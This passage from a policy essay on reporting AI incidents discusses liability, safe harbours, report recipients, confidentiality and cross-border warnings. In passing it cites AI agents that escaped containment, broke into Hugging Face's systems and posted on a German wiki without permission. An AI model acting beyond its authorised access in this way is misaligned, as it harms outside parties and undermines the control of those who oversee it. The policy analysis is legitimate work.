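A candid report can harm the company that writes it. Hoefer notes that an account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack, California's attorney general announced an investigation and members of Congress demanded the company's records. Companies that had disclosed nothing faced no such demands over incidents of their own. KQED observed in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that other developers could have had failures without disclosing them. Meta has since disclosed a containment failure.

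This partly supports mandatory reporting, because a duty that applies to every company removes some of the penalty for reporting first. But a company can still write a vague report or avoid looking for events it would have to include.

Safe harbours are meant to make honest reporting less risky for companies. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from legal liability for taking part in a reporting system, while punishing those that misreport deliberately or through negligence. GovAI recommends piloting such arrangements first.

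It is hard to decide how much a safe harbour should protect. A narrow version would stop courts and regulators from using a report against the company that filed it. Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI over the break-in, using its own logs as evidence. A broad version would also protect the company from liability for the break-in. That would encourage more reports, but it would leave victims to bear their losses and weaken the company's reason to prevent the harm. The protection for American pilots, which excludes accidents and crimes, is a compromise. The EU gives companies much less reassurance. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

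Who receives the report also matters, because people are less frank with an organisation that can punish them. Illinois sends every report to its attorney general as well as its emergency agency, which may make companies more guarded. California sends reports only to its emergency agency, although its attorney general can also pass reports on. Neither state uses a recipient as neutral as NASA, which receives pilots' reports.

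All three states keep incident reports out of public records, which should make companies more candid. But other developers may learn very little, because they will see only anonymised totals in annual reports, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which a confidential report to California officials would not have done. GovAI's proposal to share lessons across the industry could preserve some of the benefit of public disclosure if officials removed the company's name and sent out the technical warning within days.

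### Warning other countries

Incidents at American companies have reached computers abroad, but the state laws contain no rule about when to warn a foreign government. California lets officials forward incident reports only to American bodies. New York's wording, "other governmental entities", is broader but leaves the decision to officials. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows the exchange of confidential information with countries that have signed suitable agreements. They want the United States and its close allies to share selected information about AI security incidents.

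These provisions would permit a warning without requiring one. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments agreed to after the Chernobyl disaster, is a clearer model. It requires a country to notify others if a release of radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety on the other side, even if no one has been injured.

A similar trigger for AI could be an agent acting without permission on computers in another country, the theft of a dangerous model's weights, or the discovery that agents are exploiting a flaw in software used around the world. Staff could recognise these events early, without first proving that a catastrophe had become more likely. Some would be too minor to involve a foreign ministry, so governments would need a severity threshold, which the American agencies have yet to develop even for domestic use.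 OpenAI's agents began posting on the German wiki on May 24, nearly seven weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but a duty to tell the German authorities would have had no effect until somebody at OpenAI noticed the posts.
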